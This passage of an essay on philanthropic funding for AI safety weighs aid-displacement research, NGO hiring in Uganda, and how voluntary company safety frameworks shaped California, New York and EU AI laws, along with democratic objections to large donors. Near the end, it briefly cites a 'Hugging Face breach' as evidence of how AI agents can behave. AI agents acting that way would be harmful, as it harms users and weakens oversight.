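On the central figures, the donor's $10 million added $3.8 million to health spending while it lasted and left health spending $6.2 million a year lower afterwards. A plausible reason is that a ministry that has moved money from clinics to schools has hired teachers it cannot easily dismiss when the donor leaves.

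But the study shows only that donors cannot count on governments to replace lost aid. It does not prove that governments fail to replace it, because the range in the last row includes a full recovery to $100 million and higher amounts. The intervals also describe the average across many countries, and a particular government could easily fall outside them.

Dieleman and Hanlon also used a simulation to estimate that erratic aid payments reduced total government health spending by $96.9 billion between 1995 and 2010, with an uncertainty interval of $0.5 billion to $212.4 billion. If that is even roughly right, a donor who gives steadily reduces government health spending less than one who gives the same sum in bursts.

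### The 2026 estimate

The most recent large study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It covered 105 countries from 2005 to 2019 and counted the Gates Foundation's grants along with official aid. A 1 percent rise in health aid through the public sector was associated with a 0.026 percent fall in the government's own health spending the following year, both measured as shares of national income.

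Those percentages need converting before we can compare them with the earlier results. In the average country, health aid through the public sector was 0.36 percent of national income and the government's own health spending was 2.20 percent. The cut per dollar of aid is therefore roughly:

(0.026 × 2.20) ÷ 0.36 ≈ $0.16

In the same model, about 69 percent of any change in spending persists into the next year, so the immediate cut of $0.16 leads to an eventual cut of about $0.16 ÷ (1 − 0.69), or $0.52. Lu and colleagues estimated an immediate cut of $0.43 to $0.46 and an eventual cut of $1.01 to $1.14. Both newer estimates are about half the older ones or less.

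This modest effect was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured spending per person instead of as a share of national income. When aid went to NGOs or private bodies, they found neither a cut nor the increase that Lu and colleagues had reported.

Displacement is probably real but smaller than the 2010 study suggested, and it seems to happen only when the money passes through the government's own accounts. It does not always harm the public. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, pointed out that American states and local governments also divert between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar they receive from higher levels of government. They argued that the effect depends on where the diverted money goes, since a water treatment plant may save more lives than the clinic the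 donor intended, while cars for the cabinet will not. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), who defended the original finding in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, agreed that researchers had no meaningful knowledge of where the diverted money went.

Countries also differed widely from the average, and in some, domestic spending rose along with aid. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that governments divert more money when donors pay for something the government already funded than when donors extend an existing programme. The southern states fit this pattern, because they had spent little on public health before the hookworm campaign.

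### From health budgets to regulators

These findings apply only in part to regulation, mainly because a government can cut only spending that already exists. When donors began to fund METR, no government was paying for inspections of OpenAI's internal monitoring, so there was no public spending to displace. The danger is that private funding may keep a government from ever starting such inspections, and a regression on budgets cannot detect spending that would have begun without the donor.

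METR and Redwood receive their grants directly, which resembles aid to NGOs, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Federspiel and Borghi found that such aid made governments spend less. The Alignment Project is more like aid to governments, because private donors contribute to a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The finance ministry could respond by trimming the institute's own budget in the next spending round. Donors could reduce that risk by giving only while the government's contribution stays at an agreed level, as Federspiel and Borghi suggest for health.

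Saving money is also a weaker motive for governments to rely on donors in regulation than in health care. Clinics and medicines take up a large part of a poor country's budget, so a finance minister saves a lot if a donor pays for them. A safety law costs the government comparatively little, since most of the expense falls on the companies that have to comply. If private provision delays a law, it is more likely to do so by changing what officials and voters think is needed.

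The warning about donors leaving applies best to technology regulation. A government that has let donors do a job for ten years will have no trained inspectors and no budget line when they stop. It would have to build that capacity from nothing, whereas the health ministries in these studies only had to restore theirs and did not reliably do so.

### Ugandan health workers who changed employers

A private organisation can weaken a public service by hiring its staff, even if the service's budget is unchanged. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020) studied this experimentally in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*. In June 2010 a large international NGO began sending health workers into 66 villages, chosen at random from 127. The workers visited homes with pregnant women or young children, gave advice and supplied basic medicines.

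The Ugandan government had started an almost identical programme about a year earlier. It wanted two workers in each village but had found one in 73 of the 127 villages and none in the rest. The government's workers were volunteers, while the NGO's earned about $19 a month by selling household products such as soap on their visits.

The table shows the effect of the NGO's arrival by December 2012. The last three rows give the percentage-point change in the share of households that received care from a health worker in the past year.

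| Outcome | Villages that already had a government worker | Villages that had none |
|---|---|---|
| Government workers per village | −0.47 | No effect |
| Care from a government worker | −25.2 | No effect |
| Care from an NGO worker | +26.4 | +37.1 |
| Care from either | −13.8 | +31.1 |

In about half of the villages that already had a government health worker, the NGO hired that person. The total number of health workers still rose, because the NGO found somebody new in the other villages. Yet the share of households receiving care fell by 13.8 percentage points, or about 23 percent of its previous level. Infant deaths rose where the NGO hired the government's worker and fell where it hired somebody else. That comparison is less reliable than the other findings, because villages did not lose their government worker at random.

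The likely explanation is that the same people were doing a different job. The NGO paid them through sales, so they had reason to spend their visits selling. The local clinics that were supposed to replace departing volunteers were too short-staffed to keep track of them.

In the villages with no government worker, the NGO did a great deal of good, but it also made the local school 5.2 percentage points less likely to have opened at all in the previous week. The NGO had probably hired some teachers part-time, since they were among the few educated people available. In the published version, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2024) call the overall effects "nuanced" and conclude that an NGO takes the government's workers where skilled people are scarce and adds to them where skilled people are easier to find.

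Most aid organisations create the same temptation to leave government jobs, on a larger scale. Deserranno and colleagues cite research from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a new civil servant earned about $78 a month while the United Nations paid its cleaners and other lower-skilled staff $1,164. In Mozambique, NGOs paid health workers 5 to 20 times what the public sector did.

### Competition for AI safety researchers

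Skills are also scarce in AI safety and the pay gap is wide, but here companies pay the most. They hire from public institutes and from non-profits such as EleutherAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American government's AI safety institute, later joined Anthropic. A public institute that loses a researcher to a company is in much the same position as a Ugandan clinic. The researcher may still work on safety, but the company decides the purpose of that work.

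The opposite claim, that non-profits train future regulators, also has some support. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to Coefficient Giving, some MATS alumni now work at government institutes. Ashton Carter's move to the Pentagon is an older example.

Individual careers are weak evidence either way. It would be more useful to know how many researchers each public institute has gained from donor-funded groups and how many it has lost to them, but neither donors nor institutes seem to publish these numbers.

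Even without those figures, the Ugandan results suggest that the type of grant matters. A training programme increases the number of researchers, and a public institute benefits if even a few of them apply for jobs there. A grant that lets a non-profit offer high salaries to experienced researchers recruits from those already working, including in government. Both can be good uses of money, but a donor who wants governments to take over should fund training generously and check where non-profits offering high salaries find their staff.

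Public health experts have asked NGOs in Africa to limit their hiring from public services and to narrow the pay gap between the two. AI non-profits would find it hard to copy the hiring limits, because in the United States an agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff can break competition law. Each non-profit could still decide on its own not to approach the staff of public institutes.

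Demand for these researchers is about to grow, as six companies hire outside auditors under the White House accord. The audits are meant to improve oversight, but if the auditing firms recruit from public institutes, governments could become less able to check the auditors.

### Voluntary rules and the demand for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. They tested whether these groups still wanted strict regulation once companies had adopted modest voluntary programmes.

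Voters, officials and activists all became less interested in strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined the voluntary programme. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that companies can use mild self-restraint as a political strategy to avoid tougher rules. The response of officials and activists matters because people who follow an issue closely might have been expected to see through the tactic.

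Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that private action can also increase support for regulation. They describe the earlier experiments as covering six environmental issues, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. Their own two studies examined changes in corporate practice on politically contested subjects, such as cage-free eggs. Announcing such a change could raise public support for a law requiring it, apparently because people came to see the subject as one that needed regulation. The result depended on respondents' political views.

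The two findings are compatible. A voluntary programme that falls well short of a proposed law may make the law seem unnecessary, while a company that already does what the law would require shows that the law is practical. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper, adds that even when self-regulation causes delay, it saves the cost of administering public rules.

All of this research is about companies restraining themselves, and donors are in a different position. An independent evaluator's criticism of a company gives officials a reason to act, as the road tests of Volkswagen's diesels did. But a reassuring company report that names the evaluator may have the same calming effect as a voluntary programme, whatever the evaluator wrote.

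### From company frameworks to AI law

Voluntary safety frameworks for AI are a test of these ideas. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. METR, which donors fund, helped develop the idea of such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar ones.

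AI companies' safety promises did not stop California's legislature from passing SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required the largest developers to have safety plans and annual independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also said that safety protocols were necessary, so he did not treat the companies' promises as a substitute for law.

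A year later he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers face fines if they break their own published commitments. Anthropic endorsed the bill and wrote that it would formalise practices the company and many of its competitors already followed. Anthropic also argued that a mandate would stop rivals from weakening their safety commitments to gain an advantage, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. DNA manufacturers that already screened their orders supported mandatory screening for much the same reason.

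Voluntary practice therefore helped to produce this law, but it may also have limited it. McKay's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* contrasts the new bill's reliance on disclosure with the heavier approach of SB 1047. SB 53 required what the leading companies were already doing and left out the annual audits, which they were not doing. This fits the result of Malhotra and colleagues, although lobbying could explain it equally well. Two industry groups, CTA and Chamber for Progress, opposed even the milder bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*.

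California's AI safety law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published its compliance plan in December, the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In that plan, Anthropic said the law meant that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change.

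New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after an agreement that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the act closer to California's law. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. The companies' frameworks influenced the act mostly indirectly, because New York was adapting a law that had already copied them.

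European governments decided to legislate before most of the frameworks existed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the most general AI models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. This is the clearest use of self-regulation as an argument against law, and the argument failed. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, put legal duties on those developers and called for a code of practice to explain how to meet them.

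The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, drew heavily on company frameworks. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it must write and follow a safety framework, and in most cases must bring in independent external evaluators. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but their legal duties under the AI Act still apply. The European rules go further than the American ones partly because the legal obligation came first, so companies were negotiating over how to comply rather than whether there would be a law.

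Companies have also used existing commitments to argue against other rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The request was partly a reasonable attempt to avoid duplication, but it would also have let a voluntary federal agreement replace a legal duty.

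There is little sign that voluntary frameworks delayed these laws. California's law took effect little more than two years after Anthropic's first policy, whereas American advisers first recommended mandatory DNA screening in 2006 and no federal law yet requires it of every seller. There is more evidence that the frameworks weakened the American laws, since legislators found it easiest to require what companies already did. Donors who help design such frameworks therefore have reason to push for strict terms early, because a later law may go no further.

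Congress has not yet passed a comparable law, and the White House accord may make it less willing to do so. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced the demand for regulation most when a whole industry joined, and the accord includes most of the largest American AI developers. Legislators who want binding federal rules will have to explain why auditors hired by the companies are not enough, which will be harder if the auditors' first reports are reassuring.

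## Who answers for the donors' choices

A donor whose money speeds up a law also chooses which danger legislators hear about first. Nobody elected Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn or the trustees of the Gates Foundation. Some political theorists argue that this makes large-scale philanthropy hard to justify in a democracy, even when donors spend their money well.

### The democratic objection

The objection has four premises:

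1. In a democracy, people should have a roughly equal say in decisions that affect them all.
2. Large donors make decisions of that kind.
3. The people affected cannot remove the donors or overrule them.
4. Tax relief makes other taxpayers cover part of the cost.

If all four are true, rich donors hold public power that the public never gave them, and taxpayers help pay for it. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich makes this case in his book *Just Giving*, which he summarised in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He calls big philanthropy "a plutocratic element in democratic society".

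Few people reject premise 1, but they disagree about what it covers. A shopkeeper who closes a popular shop affects the whole street, yet hardly anyone thinks the neighbours should vote on it. Much of the argument therefore depends on premise 2. Emma Saunders-Hastings (2022), in *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, argues that we should judge philanthropy by its political consequences as well as its benefits. In a Prindle Institute for Ethics interview about the book, *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she asks who ought to control a given decision. Her main example is schools, where the Gates Foundation once offered to help states apply for federal education grants if they could show that they shared its priorities. She thinks the offer gave a rich donor the kind of influence that people worry about in campaign finance, even though no official took a bribe and the states wanted the money for their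 schools.

By this test, a grant for research on detecting deception in AI models raises few problems, because it doesn't take a public decision away from anyone. Helping to design the safety frameworks that legislators later copied is a harder case, and paying a Senate aide's salary is harder still.

Premise 3 is true of any foundation, because neither voters nor shareholders can remove its trustees. Reich adds that grantees rarely criticise a foundation, because they want its next grant. Some recipients can refuse the money, but the WHO could hardly give up its earmarked polio grants.

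To support premise 4, Reich compares two Americans who each gave $1,000 to a food bank in 2017. The charitable deduction saved the donor on the median income $150 in tax and the donor in the top bracket $390. Most taxpayers would have saved nothing on the same gift because they took the standard deduction instead of listing their expenses. The federal government gave up more than $50 billion in revenue through the charitable deduction in 2016. In the journal Democracy, the former foundation executive Gara LaMarche called this favourable treatment "a form of privatization".

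The richer donor in the example still gave up $610, so taxpayers did not pay for most of the gift. Reich also accepts that the very rich would have far more influence than other people even without any tax relief. Premise 4 therefore strengthens the objection but is not essential to it, and abolishing the deduction would not answer the objection.

### What voluntary provision does badly

Lester Salamon, a scholar of non-profits at Johns Hopkins University, asked what private groups do badly when they provide public services. In *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, Salamon and Toepler (2015) argue that such groups often respond to a problem before governments do, because a handful of people can start work without first stirring public concern or passing a law. But these groups tend to fail in four ways, which the table applies to AI safety.

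| Failure | Meaning | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Donors cannot raise enough money, or raise it reliably | Budgets depend partly on the price of technology shares |
| Particularism | Donors favour some groups and neglect others | The largest funders concentrate on catastrophic risks |
| Paternalism | People receive help as a gift and not as a right | Nobody outside a company can demand an inspection |
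| Amateurism | Volunteers lack professional standards | Evaluators are highly skilled, but have no settled methods for audits |

Salamon and Toepler point out that governments are strong where voluntary groups are weak, because they can tax, create legal rights and set professional standards. The two therefore work best in partnership, with the government paying for services and voluntary groups providing them. This arrangement suits welfare services better than regulation, because a charity that runs a clinic mainly lacks money, whereas METR mainly lacks the power to make a company open its files.

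### Long experiments

Reich does not want to abolish foundations. In a 2013 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he gave two arguments for them. Foundations can reduce "government orthodoxy" by supporting public goods that officials overlook, and they can take risks over a longer period than companies or politicians. He develops the second argument, which he calls discovery, in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*

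The argument is that elected governments do not know in advance which policies will work, so somebody has to experiment. Foundations can pay for experiments that would take too long, or fail too often, for voters and investors to tolerate. A successful experiment then "auditions" for public adoption, and voters or their representatives decide whether to take it over. On this view, the donor's freedom from accountability becomes useful because the public still makes the final choice.

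Andrew Carnegie's libraries are Reich's best example. Carnegie paid for the buildings, but a town usually had to promise to spend an amount equal to a tenth of the grant every year on running its library, so after ten years it had spent as much as he had. More than 1,500 libraries opened with his help, and the towns kept paying after the grants stopped.

The argument is weaker in a field with one dominant funder, because Reich expects good ideas to emerge from different foundations trying different things. If one organisation supplies about half the money, as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety, its mistakes affect about half the field. Such a funder also tends to judge its own experiments. MacArthur set the goals of its nuclear programme, hired the evaluators and decided what to do with their findings.

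Coefficient has come closer to Reich's ideal than MacArthur did, because it began funding AI safety long before the subject was popular. Some donor-funded work in the field has also won a legislature's approval. California's lawmakers could have rejected company safety frameworks but chose to require them in SB 53.

### Many funders

Even if each foundation is unaccountable, when there are many of them a researcher rejected by one can apply to another, and no single donor decides what the public hears. This defense of philanthropy fails if there is only one funder, and it is harder to assess when there are only a few.

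In *Funding Conventional Wisdom* (2013), the historian Diane Ravitch writes that twenty years earlier she would have agreed with Reich that foundations are uniquely able to take chances. American education used to have several large funders, she says, but the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations receded. She has called Bill Gates the country's unelected school superintendent.

AI safety is moving the other way, because it now has more than a dozen funders. But the number of donors can overstate how many judge grants independently. In the Stanford PACS interview, Cari Tuna describes Coefficient as infrastructure that other donors can "plug into", and says it directed over $200 million from donors other than herself and Moskovitz in 2025. This makes Coefficient less dependent on one fortune, but the same staff recommend the grants, so an applicant they reject is also rejected by every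 donor who follows their advice.

*Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich in the Boston Review, accepts that many funders and bold experiments may "mitigate somewhat" the harm that plutocratic institutions do to democracy. That estimate seems fair for AI safety.

### Causes without a majority or a market

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave Smith a different defence. He thinks philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win half the vote and have no obvious customers. His examples include global health. Coefficient also funds work on the welfare of farm animals, including shrimp, which cannot pay for it and which few American voters will make a priority.

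Salamon and Toepler describe a version of this argument by the economist Burton Weisbrod. In his theory, politicians supply the public goods that the median voter wants, which leaves minorities to pay for the rest through non-profits. On this view, donors fund what majority rule leaves out, rather than overriding democracy.

AI safety's place on Berger's list is doubtful. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. This suggests that AI safety has majority support that is not yet well organised, which is a good argument for bridge funding but a poor one for leaving the work to donors permanently. The case for permanent donor funding is stronger for technical research, which few voters would ever choose as a priority and no company has enough reason to fund.

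Weisbrod's theory assumes that many minorities each pay for what they want, but when one couple dominates the funding, their view of which neglected causes matter can prevail over everyone else's. A cause may also lack a majority because voters considered and rejected it. A donor who continues anyway should at least not pay the officials who will decide the matter.

### Congress and the Rockefeller Foundation

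In 1910 Congress had a chance to settle who would control a large foundation. That March, Rockefeller's representatives asked it to charter the Rockefeller Foundation, which he planned to start with about $50 million. His lawyer, Starr Murphy, thought New York State would grant a charter easily, but Frederick Gates wanted a national debate. The request was badly timed, because a week later the Justice Department filed its main brief in a case to break up Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil.

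*Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013), a history published by the Rockefeller Foundation itself, describes the dispute over the bill to grant the foundation a federal charter. The bill allowed Congress to amend or repeal the charter at any time, but opponents still feared a fund with a purpose as vague as "to promote the well-being of mankind". Attorney General George Wickersham warned President Taft that the power of a few men over such a sum "might be in the highest degree corrupt in its influence".

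Friendlier critics asked for specific changes. Edward Devine, a prominent figure in American charity, wanted the government to have a voice in choosing trustees, and wanted the foundation to spend its income every year and close within about a century. In 1911 Rockefeller's side offered a version of each:

- The foundation would hold no more than about $100 million.
- It would spend all its income, and spend its capital after 50 years, or after 100 if Congress and two-thirds of the directors agreed.
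- A majority of nine outsiders could veto any new trustee. They were the President, the Chief Justice, the president of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the heads of five universities.

The veto was weaker than it looked, because the university presidents could outvote the four public officials, and one of those presidents ran the University of Chicago, which Rockefeller had endowed. Even so, no large American foundation today gives outsiders as much power.

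The House passed the bill to charter Rockefeller's foundation by 152 votes to 65 in January 1913, but the Senate ran out of time. New York chartered the foundation that May without any of the concessions. By not approving it, the Senate gave up its chance to control it. The most stubborn senator, Weldon Heyburn, had a different objection, believing the foundation was a scheme to perpetuate Standard Oil.

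Abrahamson and colleagues think a federal charter would have brought more oversight and probably more political interference. They had reason to be glad that the charter failed, but their point about interference is reasonable. A president who disliked the foundation's work could have pressed the outsiders to block its trustees. In 1969 Congress took a safer approach and passed general rules on spending and lobbying for all private foundations. These rules apply equally to every donor but don't govern which causes donors choose.

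### Farm agents on a donor's payroll

While senators argued about the charter, another Rockefeller charity was already paying federal employees. The boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, had crossed from Mexico into Texas in 1892. Seaman Knapp, an agricultural scientist, ran a federal programme that used demonstration plots to teach farmers how to cope with it. Congress funded this work only in states the beetle had reached.

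The General Education Board, which Rockefeller had set up to improve southern schools, offered to pay for the others, reasoning that farmers could not support better schools until they earned more. In April 1906 it signed an agreement with the Department of Agriculture and gave $7,000 for one agent in Mississippi. The department appointed and supervised the agents, and the board only paid. When the weevil reached a state, the department took over the cost and the board moved on to the next state.

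The board's money was bridge funding with a clear rule for the handover. The board spent $925,750 between 1906 and 1914. In 1913 it paid nearly $200,000 and the department paid about $300,000, so donor money covered about 40 percent of that year's total. The board also had some influence beyond its formal role, encouraging Knapp to move from pest control to general farm education, including canning clubs for women and clubs for children.

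The agreement was not secret, but neither side had published it. On 1 April 1914 the Senate asked the Secretary of Agriculture to explain the board's relationship with the U.S. Department of Agriculture, and he replied in the department's *Rockefeller foundation* (1914). Some members of Congress accused the Rockefellers of undue influence. That year the Smith–Lever Act made farm education a permanent public programme and barred the board from taking part. The county agents "long outlasted" the board's involvement, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*.

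The public gained a lasting service, and a government department controlled the agents throughout. The arrangement still caused a scandal because Congress had not consented to it. If the department had published the agreement in 1906, Congress could have objected when it covered only one man in Mississippi.

Congress later went further with a general ban on outside pay for federal staff, which notes in the U.S. Code trace to an act of March 1917. The present version, the U.S. Code's *Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States*, applies to both the person who pays and the person who accepts. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 209* (2004) summarises it as a rule that only the United States may pay employees for their official duties. The ban covers the executive branch and independent agencies but does not mention Congress.

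### AI fellows in government offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that donors were paying for AI advisers inside the US government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Coefficient had helped to start, was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some fellows worked for committees that were considering AI rules.

Critics told Politico that the money was steering Washington towards speculative future dangers and away from present harms, such as biased algorithms. They also suspected that the proposed licences for powerful models would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. They pointed out that Coefficient had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that its leaders had close personal ties to Anthropic.

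Horizon's organisers denied promoting a policy agenda. They said the fellowship brought technical expertise into government and that the host offices directed the fellows' work. That expertise is needed, because Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Outside funding for fellows is also an old practice. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run fellowships in Congress since 1973, and in 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that supported its AI fellows.

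| | Farm agents, 1906–1914 | Horizon's AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed the work | Department of Agriculture | The host office |
| Who chose the people | Department of Agriculture | Horizon selects candidates, and offices choose among them |
| What they did | Taught farmers a tested method | Advise on policy and legislation |
| What the public could know | Nobody had published the agreement | Horizon names its fellows on its website |

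Horizon is more open than the General Education Board was, but it has more influence over who does the work. A donor does not have to instruct fellows if the selection process already favours people who share the donor's priorities. The work is also more sensitive. Farmers could see whether Knapp's method saved their cotton, but nobody can easily tell which bill a different adviser would have recommended.

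The law now has this backwards, because a foundation can pay an aide who helps a senator write the rules for AI but may not directly pay a clerk at the Department of Commerce, though a 1970 law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits. Congress could fix this by paying for its own technical fellows. Otherwise, donors could pool their money and let an independent panel choose the fellows, much as the Gujarat experiment separated the factories' money from the choice of auditor.

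### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The critics' suspicion about the companies is more serious when a donor's wealth comes from one of them. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its 26 percent stake in OpenAI. If the stake is worth $220 billion, a law that cut the company's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation $2.2 billion, about nine times what Manifund expects it to give to AI safety this year. The foundation's directors could act in good faith and still find it easier to fund work on biosecurity than a campaign for strict rules on OpenAI.

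The stake also gives the foundation powers that no other donor has. It appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments on safety before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. This bargain resembled the one Congress declined in 1913. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at that time, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

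Selling its shares would remove the OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest and, eventually, its control of the company. The law generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares, so if the Foundation becomes a private foundation, as Berger expects, it will probably have to sell some of its stake.

Anthropic's shares are spread among more donors. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Anthropic's founders and employees may soon give billions. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said Coefficient lacks the personal stakes of the people running the two companies. He expects the new money to come from many individuals, so he cannot predict how much Coefficient will receive.

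Rules that trace dollars will not solve the problem. Suppose a fund receives $60 million from donors with no AI shares and $40 million from Anthropic employees, and wants to give $20 million to evaluators and $80 million to other projects. Without changing any grants, it can truthfully say that all the evaluators' money came from donors with no AI shares. What matters is whether the fund's managers would back an evaluator whose findings could cost the Anthropic employees a lot of money.

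### Does the money help the companies, or frighten people?

The evidence that this funding favours AI companies is mixed. Donors train many people whom the companies then hire, and binding rules can be easier for rich companies to follow. But donors have also paid for work that the companies disliked. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Coefficient had funded, co-sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. That bill and SB 53 placed their main duties on the largest developers, which is evidence against the idea that they were meant to protect those developers from small rivals.

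Other critics think the donors exaggerate the danger. Smith reports that people in the industry who hold this view have targeted Coefficient for its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, combined the complaints of exaggeration and self-interest when he accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it.

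Donors who believe that AI could be catastrophic tend to fund people who agree, and those people are more likely to study worrying results than reassuring ones. So many alarming papers are weak evidence by themselves. But donor-funded evaluators do not always reach alarming conclusions. In October, METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Berger says events are now bearing out what his colleagues predicted. The Hugging Face breach supports his view of how AI agents can behave, but does not settle how likely a catastrophe is.

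Neither group of critics would have much influence over the next round of grants. The table lists the main safeguards that funders and evaluators currently use.

| Safeguard | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving away AI shares | Coefficient and Good Ventures, by default | Does not bind other donors who follow Coefficient's advice |
| Refusing money from the industry | Astralis and METR | Pooled funds can blur where money comes from |
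| Publishing grants | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Coefficient's database omits some large grants |
| Sharing out decisions | Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders | The donors can still stop paying |
| Legal commitments | OpenAI Foundation | The public depends on the attorneys general to enforce them |

These measures reduce particular conflicts of interest, and METR's critical reviews of Anthropic suggest that evaluators can keep some independence. There is no good evidence on whether donors' shareholdings change which grants they make. None of these measures lets the affected public reverse a decision, so they do not address premise 3.

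Reich and Saunders-Hastings propose changes that would go a little further. Saunders-Hastings would allow the tax deduction only for gifts without conditions. This would give more grantees the kind of freedom the ICCT had, but donors would still choose the grantees. Reich wants foundations to close after about a century and to submit their strategies to expert review. The time limit would not affect AI donors who intend to spend their money within a decade or two, but review could start immediately. Coefficient could invite critics from both sides to examine its AI grants each year, publish their reviews and reply to each point, much as American agencies must respond to significant public comments before they finalise a rule.
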